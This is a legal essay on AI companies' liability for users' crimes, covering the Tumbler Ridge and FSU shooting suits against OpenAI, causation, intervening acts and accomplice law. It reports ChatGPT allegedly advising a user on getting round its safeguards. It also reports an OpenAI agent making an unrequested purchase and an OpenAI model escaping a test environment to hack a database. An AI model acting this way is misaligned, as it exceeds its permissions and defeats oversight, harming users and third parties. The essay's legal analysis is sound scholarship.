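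OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that she complained about the newer versions, said she would use another model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent. These figures come from TechCrunch's coverage of the filing, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises.

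The claimants dispute OpenAI's account, alleging that updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI rejects this and accuses them of quoting the conversations selectively. Journalists have also found evidence against OpenAI's account. An analysis in The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) found that she pushed past ChatGPT's refusals, and *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting round its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

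If OpenAI's figures are accurate, they are good evidence that refusals can drive a user to a competitor, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT contributed nothing. A count of refusals doesn't show what happened in the other conversations, and one answer can matter more than many refusals. A later fall in use also doesn't cancel earlier help. If she did transfer her ChatGPT history to another model, some of that help may have continued there.

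Grok's existence doesn't settle whether ChatGPT was a cause of the attack either. If ChatGPT gave her nothing she used, it is not a cause under any of the tests, and OpenAI doesn't need to argue that she could have got the same help elsewhere. If both chatbots gave her the same useful help, neither may be a but-for cause, but both could pass the NESS test. To decide between these possibilities, a court would need to know what each system told her and what she did with it. The ChatGPT logs cover only part of that. Canadian police told Bloomberg that they had obtained information from several digital platforms, but their criminal investigation continues.

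Much of the litigation concerns OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the police. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to do so, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports. Although another chatbot could have supplied the answers ChatGPT gave, it could not have provided a warning based on what OpenAI knew in June 2025. On this claim, the but-for question is whether the police would have prevented the attack if OpenAI had called them. The shooter's later use of Grok has little bearing on that question.

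OpenAI's main defence to the failure-to-warn claim is that the law does not require it to report a user's possible crimes. It argues that it is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but an apology does not establish a legal duty. If the court finds no such duty, this part of the case could end without anyone deciding whether a warning would have made a difference.

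## When a later actor's choice ends an earlier actor's liability

A supplier that helped to cause a crime may still escape liability because somebody else chose to commit it. This defence differs from the argument that the user could have found the same help elsewhere. The supplier can admit that its product made a difference and still argue that the user's choice ended its liability.

### Why courts stop at some causes

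The causes of any harm go back indefinitely. The phishing victim would have kept her money if the fraudster had not written to her, but also if his parents had never met or if nobody had invented email. All of these causes pass the but-for test, yet nobody thinks his parents owe her anything. Courts therefore also require proximate cause, the legal limit on which causes of a harm a defendant must answer for. Despite its name, a proximate cause need not be close in time or space, so someone who posts poison to a victim abroad is no less liable because of the distance. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* uses the term "scope of liability" instead.

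Section 29 of the *Restatement* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In a standard example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a small child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless, and the child would not have been hurt if he had kept the gun. But he was careless because she might have shot someone, not because she might have dropped the gun, so he is not liable for the broken toe.

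Section 34 extends this scope-of-risk test to intervening acts, which are later acts, usually another person's, that come between a defendant's conduct and the harm. The court asks whether the later event, be it a theft, a careless driver's mistake or a storm, was among the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré defended an older view that a later person's free, informed and deliberate act normally breaks the chain of causation. A person acting under threat is not free, and a person who has been deceived is not informed. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken, and the fire is about to go out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on it. If the forest burns down, most people would say the stranger caused the damage.

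A Kentucky court reasoned much the same way in *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910). A man had lit a match that ignited petrol vapour from a derailed tank car. The court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire. English criminal law still follows this approach in some cases. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a drug supplier had not caused the death of an adult who freely injected himself.

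Under the older view, adults are responsible for their own choices, and others don't have to police them. But courts that applied this view without exceptions would excuse people whose only job was to prevent the later act.

### When the crime is the danger itself

Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* states the main exception. If the likelihood of another person's act is one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent, that act does not end the defendant's liability, even if it is a crime. Without this exception, a defendant who had a duty to guard against crime could escape liability whenever a crime took place.

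In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked while he went out for about two hours to get wallpaper. A thief walked in and stole jewellery and clothes. The thief's choice was free, informed and deliberate, so on the older view it would normally have ended the decorator's liability. The Court of Appeal still held the decorator liable, because theft was exactly what he should have guarded against by locking the door.

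Hart and Honoré accepted that the law sometimes imposes liability of this kind. On their account, the decorator gave the thief an opportunity but did not cause the theft, and the law holds people liable for providing such opportunities only in special circumstances. Under the *Restatement*, by contrast, his liability is an ordinary result of the scope-of-risk test. The difference matters most in a new field such as AI, where courts have not yet settled which opportunities for crime a company must guard against.

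The scope-of-risk test also has a weakness, because its result depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. Suppose the thief had also knocked over a candle and burned the house down. The fire falls outside the risk of an unlocked door if the court describes that risk as "theft", but within it if the court describes it as "harm done by intruders". Similarly, an AI company's lawyer could describe the risk of weak safeguards very narrowly, while a victim's lawyer could simply call it "misuse".

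### Contributions too small to count

Section 36 of the Third *Restatement* removes liability for some very small contributions in cases covered by section 27, where the harm had more than one sufficient cause. Someone who carelessly drops a lit match into a forest fire adds to the fire but isn't liable for the destruction of the forest. The rule does not protect anyone whose conduct was a but-for cause, however small the contribution. If a fraud would have failed without one translated sentence, the company that supplied it cannot rely on section 36.

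Many trivial contributions could leave a victim with nobody to sue except the criminal. Suppose the fraudster needs 50 personal details to convince a victim, and 100 carelessly built apps each leak one. No app is a but-for cause, because he would still have had 99 details without it. Each app supplied only 1 percent of what he had, so a court might call every contribution trivial and hold none of the developers liable. If only 50 apps had leaked a detail, each leak would have been a but-for cause and section 36 would not have applied, so the 100 developers would escape liability only because more of them had been careless.

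A court could avoid this by comparing the contributions with one another. A match is trivial beside a forest fire, but one leaked detail is no smaller than any of the other 99. Maryland's highest court took a similar approach in *Woodyear v. Schaefer* (1881), where a slaughterhouse was one of many polluters of a stream. The court observed that one person's drop of poison in a cup may be harmless while fifty people's drops may kill, and that excusing all of them would be unacceptable. However, the claimant wanted the pollution to stop, and it is easier to order one polluter to stop than to decide how much it should pay.

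The fraudster's own contribution is never trivial, so his victim always has at least one person to sue. Suing him may be of little use if he lives abroad, has spent the money or never revealed his name.

### Whether a longer chain protects the companies at its start

Courts have sometimes ended liability because the chain of causes was long. In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), a railroad carelessly set fire to its own woodshed, and the fire spread to a house 130 feet away. New York's highest court refused to make the railroad pay for the house, partly because it feared that liability would otherwise have no end. Most American courts later rejected this strict limit on liability for fires.

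Under the scope-of-risk test, the number of links in the causal chain does not matter in itself. If each of five later events is 95 percent likely once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a 77 percent chance. A single later event with a 5 percent chance is much harder to foresee, although it adds only one link. The number of users matters too. If a million people use a product and one in 100,000 uses it for fraud, its maker should expect about ten fraudsters, even if it has no reason to suspect any particular customer.

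A long chain of actors can still affect a company's control over the harm. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns. The court noted that the guns passed through distributors and shops, and often through later buyers or thieves, and it asked whether the makers were well placed to prevent the shootings.

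In an AI chain, a supplier further from the user can have more control over how its model is used than a supplier closer to the user. The fraudster uses the closed model partly through another company's app, but the model's maker can still filter requests and close accounts. The maker of the open-weight model can do nothing about an existing copy, even if the fraudster downloads it directly. The number of companies between a supplier and a crime is therefore a poor guide to whether the supplier could have prevented it.

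### Negligence and the misuse of foundation models

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, is the fullest recent treatment of these questions. He defends negligence, or liability for failing to take reasonable care, as the main basis for suing the makers of foundation models. He says it is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them under existing law.

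Ramakrishnan contrasts negligence with strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a model makes sending emails so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. He finds it highly implausible that a developer should be liable for either crime simply because it released the model. The model in his email example closely resembles the agent tool in the phishing campaign.

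He argues in part that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot easily foresee or insure against them all. Such a model also benefits many people in ways that earn its developer nothing. Developers who had to pay for every misuse would have a strong incentive to make their models refuse useful requests that a few people might abuse. Under a negligence rule, a court can weigh those benefits when deciding whether a developer acted reasonably.

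Ramakrishnan also considers limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. He doubts courts would accept this, because they have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them. This distinction gives sellers some of the protection they would get from the older view of intervening acts. He also thinks it would be hard to decide which abilities qualify without making the same judgements that negligence already requires.

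Some people in the AI industry appear to think that the maker of a general-purpose model should never be liable for misuse, a position Ramakrishnan calls "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". He does not try to settle how far liability should extend, but he suggests that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early by ruling that the developer owed no duty, acted reasonably or did not cause the harm. Judges already do this in other areas, ruling, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold a valid driving licence.

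His point about foresight is stronger for unusual crimes than for common ones. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports about scams on their own services, so they could hardly call phishing unforeseeable. A court hearing a phishing case would spend more time on what a reasonable company would have done to prevent it, and at what cost.

Phishing victims face another obstacle before the question of proximate cause arises. According to Ramakrishnan, American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Someone a criminal has physically injured does not face that obstacle. A phishing victim might therefore lose her case against the suppliers even if they were careless and the fraud was exactly the danger they had ignored.

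### The parties to the phishing campaign

Leaving aside the rule on financial loss, the scope-of-risk test gives the following results for the fraudster's suppliers:

| Party | What could make it careless | Whether the fraudster's choice ends its liability |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the closed model | Ignoring clear signs of fraud in his chats | No, because monitoring exists partly to stop fraud |
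| Maker of the open-weight model | Releasing the model without reasonable tests or precautions | Not if the danger of fraud was one reason the release was careless |
| Fine-tuner (the hobbyist) | Removing the refusals and offering the copy to anyone | No, because criminal use is the obvious danger |
| Developer of the writing app | Ignoring warnings about his account | No, if the warnings pointed to fraud |
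| Search engine | Nothing, if it gave him only its ordinary service | The question does not arise |
| Maker of the agent tool | Allowing mass messages to strangers without any checks | No, because mass fraud is a main reason for such checks |

The fraudster's choice rarely excuses a supplier that was careless because it ignored the danger of fraud, and a supplier that was not careless needs no excuse. Most of the dispute will therefore be about whether the supplier owed a duty and what reasonable care required. On Hart and Honoré's view, by contrast, the fraudster's choice would protect all six suppliers unless a court found a special reason to hold them responsible for giving him an opportunity.

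The maker of the open-weight model can point to two intervening acts, the hobbyist's removal of the refusals and the fraudster's use of the copy. Ramakrishnan discusses a simpler case where a developer gives a model to a university that carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks that if a patient is misdiagnosed, the university may be liable, but not the developer, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. A public release is different because the developer does not choose who receives the model. The developer may have no reason to distrust any one person but still know that somebody will remove the refusals. That makes the hobbyist's act foreseeable, but a court would still have to decide whether the danger outweighed the benefits of open release.

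Two later acts do little to relieve the suppliers of liability. The victim typed in her own password because the fraudster had deceived her, so her choice was not informed. The bank's fraud desk then overlooked the transfer. Its carelessness may make the bank liable as well, but suppliers can expect some frauds to get past a bank, and one party's failure to stop a crime does not normally excuse another party that contributed to it earlier.

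### Whether an AI system can break the chain

The tools in the phishing campaign do what the fraudster wants, but other AI systems act in ways nobody asked for. Ramakrishnan mentions an OpenAI agent that spent $31 of its user's money on eggs without an instruction that justified the purchase. In a more serious incident in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. A developer might argue that the AI system itself was the intervening actor in such cases.

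On Hart and Honoré's view, this argument should fail, because only a person's free, informed and deliberate act breaks the chain. The law does not recognise AI systems as persons, and nobody can sue or punish one. Courts have long dealt with things that move or act without being legally responsible, such as animals and machines. For example, if a dog bites a visitor, its owner can't avoid liability by saying that the dog decided to bite.

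Even if some philosophers come to believe that an advanced AI system makes free choices, that would not settle whether those choices should end its developer's liability. If they did, the victim would be left to seek compensation from a system that has no money and is not a legal person, and developers would have less reason to prevent harmful behaviour as their systems became more autonomous.

Section 34 of the Third *Restatement* applies the same test to human acts and natural forces, so a court wouldn't need to decide whether an AI system has free will. It would ask whether the system's behaviour was among the risks that made its developer's conduct careless. If a company gives an agent access to customers' money without testing how the agent spends it, an unwanted purchase is one of those risks, but a bizarre act that no reasonable test would have revealed may not be.

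Ramakrishnan worries about a different gap. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the agent can't be liable, and the developer may not be either, because the customer lost only money. He proposes that courts require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional civil wrongs if a person did them. He also proposes that clearly faulty behaviour by a model be enough evidence of carelessness for a claim to reach a jury. Under these rules, an AI system's apparent wrongdoing would count against its developer instead of protecting the developer from liability.

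These proposals fit a system that deceives people itself better than one that helps a human deceive them. If the agent tool in the phishing campaign has no reason to doubt the messages it sends, a person in its position would not be committing a crime, so the victim would need another basis for her claim.

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not defend themselves by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 introduced this rule, which has been in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. The rule therefore covers a model's maker, a fine-tuner, an application developer and a user.

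The statute does not make anyone liable, and claimants must still prove every part of their case. Defendants can still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The maker of the agent tool could not defend itself by saying that the agent had sent the fraudster's messages on its own, but it could still argue that it could not have foreseen the fraud, or that the fraudster and the other suppliers were to blame.

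Courts may find it hard to separate the argument AB 316 forbids from the one it permits. "The system acted on its own" and "no reasonable developer could have predicted what the system did" can describe the same event. The second argument at least requires evidence about what the developer tested and knew, so AB 316 may still be useful if it makes companies defend their own conduct. The law has no effect on a defence based on a human criminal's choice, which is the usual issue in misuse cases.

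### The Florida State University cases

Lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University may test that defence. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the accused man's beliefs and that OpenAI's systems failed to flag his conversations for human review (News4JAX, 2026). Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment (giving something to a person who is likely to use it dangerously).

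Reese Gourley, a survivor, also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, filed in the same federal district, also names Sam Altman, as does Madison Askins's complaint of the same title.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing and wants the court to dismiss the claims. In one case, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a filing covering three of the suits, it argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

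The argument that OpenAI could not have known may refer to this man's plan or to the prospect that some user would commit such a crime. Perhaps nobody at the company knew about his plan. But Joshi told reporters that "OpenAI knew this would happen" and that it was only a matter of time, according to Fortune (2026). She seems to mean that the company could foresee that some user would commit such a crime, which it could do without suspecting any individual.

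Florida law gives both sides an argument. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992), the state's supreme court held that a defendant has a duty of care when its conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. Proximate cause depends on the facts of the injury, but the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. Joshi can argue that violence by a user was a general risk of offering ChatGPT without adequate safeguards. OpenAI can reply that knowing that crime occurs doesn't make every criminal's act foreseeable, and that the gunman's decision was his own.

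How much OpenAI had to know also depends on the claim. A claim that it should have warned someone is hard to sustain if nobody there knew of a threat. A negligent entrustment claim is also hard to sustain if nothing in the man's conversations showed that he was dangerous. But a claim that OpenAI designed its safeguards badly does not require knowledge of his plan, because the alleged fault is that its systems failed to detect the danger. Section 449 would help Joshi most on this last claim, because the risk of violence is what would make it careless to design safeguards that miss signs of violence.

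In the Tumbler Ridge cases, by contrast, OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's account, so it would find it much harder to say that it knew nothing. If courts excuse companies that fail to notice threats but hold liable those that notice and do too little, companies will have a reason not to look. Ramakrishnan raises a similar concern in a summary in the ALI Adviser. He expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which is one reason he wants regulation as well as lawsuits. Courts could reduce the problem by asking what a company should have known, since a company would then gain less from staying ignorant.

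OpenAI's argument about factual information mainly concerns freedom of speech and whether the company did anything wrong. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the court accepts OpenAI's position on speech, it may never decide whether the gunman's choice ended the company's liability.

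As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's requests for dismissal. An earlier Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, offers only limited guidance. A federal judge refused to dismiss it in 2025, and Ramakrishnan notes that the companies later agreed to settle. But the case concerned a teenager's suicide, so no other person's crime came between the chatbot and the death.

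Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also began an investigation of OpenAI itself and later expanded it to consider criminal charges, according to WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). He does not appear to have brought any charges so far. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that OpenAI responded to the investigation as it did to the lawsuits, by saying that the information was already public.

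Separately, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's *Complaint* (2026) began a civil case against several OpenAI companies and Altman on 1 June. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). The judge decided which court should hear the state's consumer-protection claims and did not rule on whether ChatGPT caused the shooting. Uthmeier has since asked for an order to stop OpenAI's development work.

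He has also called for new laws imposing criminal penalties on technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). His proposal suggests he doubts that existing criminal law is enough. A prosecutor charging a company as an accomplice would normally have to prove more than carelessness, including what the company knew and intended.

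## When providing help makes someone an accomplice

Under the law of complicity, a person who helps with a crime can be guilty of it even if it would have happened without their help. Complicity requires a weaker link between the help and the harm than causation does, but the helper must have a guilty state of mind, usually a wish for the crime to succeed.

### A judge's telegram

The classic example is the Alabama Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge* (1894). Robert Ross fled Scottsboro, and four armed men of the Skelton family rode after him to kill him. One of Ross's relatives telegraphed a warning to Stevenson, where Ross was heading. John Tally, a judge with family ties to the Skeltons, then telegraphed his friend, the operator in Stevenson: "Do not let party warned get away. Say nothing." The operator held back the warning, and the Skeltons killed Ross.

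The killers in *State v. Tally* might well have killed Ross without Tally's help, but the court held that this did not matter. Help is enough if it makes the crime easier, and Tally had taken away a chance of survival, whether or not Ross would have used it. The case was an impeachment, and Justice McClellan's judgment removed Tally from office.

Tally had no agreement with the Skeltons, who did not know about his telegram. But the court did require his help to have some effect. He had also kept watch at the Scottsboro telegraph office, which alone would not have made him guilty because it neither encouraged the killers nor gave them any practical advantage. The court compared this to an earlier Alabama case in which a man who wanted a prisoner dead shouted his approval to the mob attacking the prisoner. The man was not an accomplice because there was no proof that the mob had heard him.

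Under this rule, it is no defense that the user could have got the same help elsewhere. If the maker of a writing tool supplied the message used in a fraud because it wanted the fraud to succeed, it could not defend itself by showing that two other tools would have written an equally good message.

### Purpose and knowledge

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal laws. Section 2.03, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, makes the but-for test a minimum requirement for causing a result, but section 2.06 has no such requirement for accomplices. It makes a person an accomplice if he has "the purpose of promoting or facilitating" an offence and either asks someone to commit it or "aids or agrees or attempts to aid" in planning or committing it. A person with a legal duty to prevent the offence is also an accomplice if he has the same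 purpose and fails to make a proper effort to prevent it. New Jersey's statute (2023) uses nearly the same words. Because attempts count, the Code goes further than *Tally*, and the man who shouted at the mob could be an accomplice under it even if nobody heard him.

Purpose is a strict requirement. Under the Code, a person acts with purpose if a result is his "conscious object", and with knowledge if he is practically certain it will follow. A shopkeeper who sells a phone to a man he knows to be a fraudster, and who cares only about the price, has knowledge but not purpose. He would not be an accomplice in New Jersey, but he might be one in Washington State, where the statute on Code Publishing's website requires only knowledge that the help will promote or facilitate the crime.

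The Code's drafters considered a middle course, in which knowingly giving substantial help was enough to make someone an accomplice, but the Institute rejected it. The Marshall Islands adopted a rule of that kind, which the UN's crime office (UNODC) reproduces in *Section 2.06*.

An accomplice does not always have to want the final result. Under New Hampshire General Court's *Title LXII*, which follows the Code on this point, if an offence consists of causing a result, such as a death, a person who purposely helps with the dangerous conduct needs only the state of mind towards that result that the offence requires. If a man urges his friend to race through a town and the friend kills a pedestrian, both can be guilty of a negligent killing that neither of them wanted.

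*Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985), by the legal scholar Sanford Kadish, explains why the law separates complicity from causation. Kadish started from the view of free choice defended by Hart and Honoré, in which a helper does not cause a criminal's decision the way a match causes a fire, because the criminal could have chosen differently. If causation were the only basis for guilt, the helper would escape it, so the law needs a second basis, in which the helper's guilt derives from the criminal's. Kadish's account also explains why courts don't apply the but-for test to help. Nobody can establish what a free person would have done without the help, so courts ask only whether it could have contributed.

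Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, disagrees. In *Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability* (2007), he argues that accomplices generally either cause the harm or make it more likely, so the law doesn't need a separate category for them. Tally fits that description, since he reduced Ross's chance of escape. But under Moore's approach, courts would still have to decide what a helper must know or want, and lawsuits against companies usually depend on the answer.

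### Civil aiding and abetting

Victims can also sue someone who helped a wrongdoer. The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which the U.S. Supreme Court summarised in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there and apparently knew nothing about the killing. But she had lived with him for five years while he went out most evenings and came home with antiques and jewellery. She kept the books for his sales, recorded no payments to suppliers, and falsified her tax returns when he told her to. A federal appeals court held her liable for Halberstam's death because she had knowingly helped with property crimes, and violence is a foreseeable risk of such crimes.

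The court set out three requirements:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware, when giving the help, of having a role in illegal or wrongful activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the main wrong.

It also listed six factors for deciding whether help was substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

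Knowledge and help can partly make up for each other. Courts demand stronger evidence that the defendant meant to take part when the help was slight or routine than when it was direct and extraordinary, because they can more easily infer intent from extraordinary help. A taxi driver who drops a burglar at a house has done nothing unusual, so the victim would need good evidence that the driver knew the plan. If the driver waits outside with the engine running and helps to load a safe into the car, his behaviour is most of the evidence that he knew. But some knowledge and some help are always required. A driver who sincerely believes he is helping a customer move house is not an accomplice, however much he helps.

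### Social media companies and a terrorist attack

In 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that lets victims of international terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gave substantial help. They alleged that ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit members and raise money, that recommendation algorithms had shown its videos to interested users, and that the companies knew this but removed too little.

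In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities, which satisfied the first two *Halberstam* requirements. The claim failed on the third. The six factors show how different the companies' position was from Hamilton's:

| Factor | Linda Hamilton | The social media companies |
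|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Burglaries, which paid only if someone could sell the goods | A terrorist attack with no alleged link to the use of their platforms |
| Amount of help | Bookkeeping for the whole business | The same services that everyone else received |
| Presence | Absent | Absent |
| Relationship | Live-in partner | Arm's length, as with billions of other users |
| State of mind | Willing partner in his crimes | No intent to support ISIS |
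| Duration | About five years | Several years |

The Court treated the case mainly as one about failing to stop ISIS, and the relatives could not identify any duty requiring the companies to remove its accounts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*, a law professor's commentary on the decision, agrees that a company should not be liable for providing an off-the-shelf service on the same terms it offers everyone else.

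The Supreme Court also criticised the lower court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS rather than on whether the companies had culpably taken part in what ISIS did. Knowing exactly how much a chatbot raised a fraudster's chance of success would therefore not settle whether its maker was an accomplice.

The relatives came somewhat closer with their allegation that Google had reviewed and approved some ISIS videos before sharing advertising revenue with the people who posted them. But they gave no amounts in their complaint, and the Court pointed out that Google might have approved a single video and paid $50.

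The Court left open the possibility that a company could be an accomplice if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, sold a terrorist group something especially dangerous, or deliberately promoted the group's content. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was narrow, because it rested on the allegations in this complaint and in a companion case.

### Gun makers and dishonest dealers

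Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case about a supply chain, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). The Mexican government had sued seven American gun companies over violence by drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits about criminal misuse of their products, but not if they knowingly broke a law on gun sales and the violation proximately caused the harm. Mexico argued that the companies had done so by aiding and abetting illegal sales to traffickers. According to FindLaw (2025), the complaint accused them of supplying dealers they knew were selling illegally, failing to control their distribution networks, and designing and marketing guns to appeal to cartels.

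The Court unanimously dismissed the case. It had "little doubt" that some dealers sold guns to traffickers and that the makers knew it. But Mexico had not identified a particular illegal sale that a company had assisted, or named the dishonest dealers. Because its accusation was so broad, Mexico had to allege help that was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". The makers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to believe that the makers knew which dealers were breaking the law. The makers' failure to police the dealers was only an omission, and law-abiding customers also bought the guns that cartels liked. Justice Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that Mexico was blaming a whole industry for practices that lawmakers had chosen not to prohibit (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*).

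The Court contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). The pharmacy supplied a small-town doctor who was distributing morphine illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one received 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the authorities had warned it that doctors were using it as an illegal source. According to Mexico's own complaint, the gun makers sold to everyone on the same terms.

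An AI supply chain can resemble the gun trade, with an application developer between a model's maker and its users. But a gun maker has no further contact with a gun after selling it, while the maker of a closed model handles every request the app sends. A court might therefore expect the model's maker to know more than a gun maker about what users do.

### An internet provider and music piracy

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the internet provider Cox had received far more specific warnings. Over about two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used for piracy. Cox sent warnings and suspended some connections, but it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.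 A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

The justices reversed the finding of liability on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways. One is to show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as the file-sharing companies in *Grokster* (2005) did when they marketed their software as a tool for piracy. The other is to show that the provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony itself had escaped liability for its Betamax video recorder in 1984 because people could also use it lawfully. Cox had neither induced infringement nor tailored its service to it, and knowing about piracy without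 doing enough to stop it did not make the company liable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept aiding and abetting as a third way to prove liability. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If someone hands over a gun and is certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, the law can treat him as having intended to help, even if he did not want anyone to be shot.

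The music companies still lost on that approach because of what Sotomayor called an "informational gap". Their notices identified only internet connections, so Cox could not tell which member of a household had copied the music, or whether a neighbour had borrowed the Wi-Fi password. Some connections belonged to regional providers with thousands of customers of their own. Sotomayor compared these providers to the middlemen in the gun trade.

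Sotomayor also argued that the majority's rule protects providers who know far more than Cox did. For example, it would protect a provider that sold a connection to a customer who said another provider had cut him off after years of piracy, because the seller would not have encouraged piracy and its service would have many lawful uses.

### How far *Cox* reaches

*Cox* interprets the Copyright Act, which does not expressly make anyone liable for infringement by others. The majority was unwilling to expand a form of liability that judges had created without clear instructions from Congress. Crouch explains in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) that the Court has long borrowed ideas for copyright from the patent statute, which has separate rules for inducement and for specially adapted products. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's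 blog, predicts that defendants will also try to use the decision in trademark cases.

*Cox* applies less directly to fraud and violence, because state law governs most claims about them and state courts can develop their own rules. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), for instance, a California appeals court required a defendant to have actual knowledge of the specific wrong that it had substantially assisted. It did not require either of the *Cox* categories, encouragement or a product without lawful uses. The *Cox* majority also did not discuss *Taamneh* or *Smith & Wesson*, so its two categories are hard to read as a complete account of aiding and abetting.

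Still, AI companies will probably quote *Cox* in such cases, since all three decisions reject holding a company liable for an ordinary service merely because it knows that some people misuse it. *Taamneh* is the better guide to AI-assisted crime because it draws on general principles of aiding and abetting and allows liability when a company's help is unusually direct or its knowledge unusually precise.

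Even within copyright, *Cox* concerns only a company's liability for what its users do. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) notes that the ruling does not directly affect a company's liability for its own infringement, and may draw more attention to such claims. This matters for AI because a chatbot produces text itself, whereas Cox only carried files between other people.

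### Whether small contributions add up

A victim of the phishing campaign can't establish that each supplier gave the fraudster substantial help just by showing that they all helped and that their combined help was substantial, because a whole can have a property that its parts lack. If a thousand strangers each give a man one cent and he buys a crowbar with the ten dollars, the crowbar is substantial help to a burglar, but no single cent is.

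Compounding makes the argument look stronger than it is. In the five-step example, one supplier's help added 1.9 percentage points alone but 12.3 when the other four had helped too. A court might reasonably call 12.3 points substantial, but it would then be relying on that supplier's own effect, not on the size of the total. A supplier that didn't know about the other four also couldn't know that its help had such a large effect.

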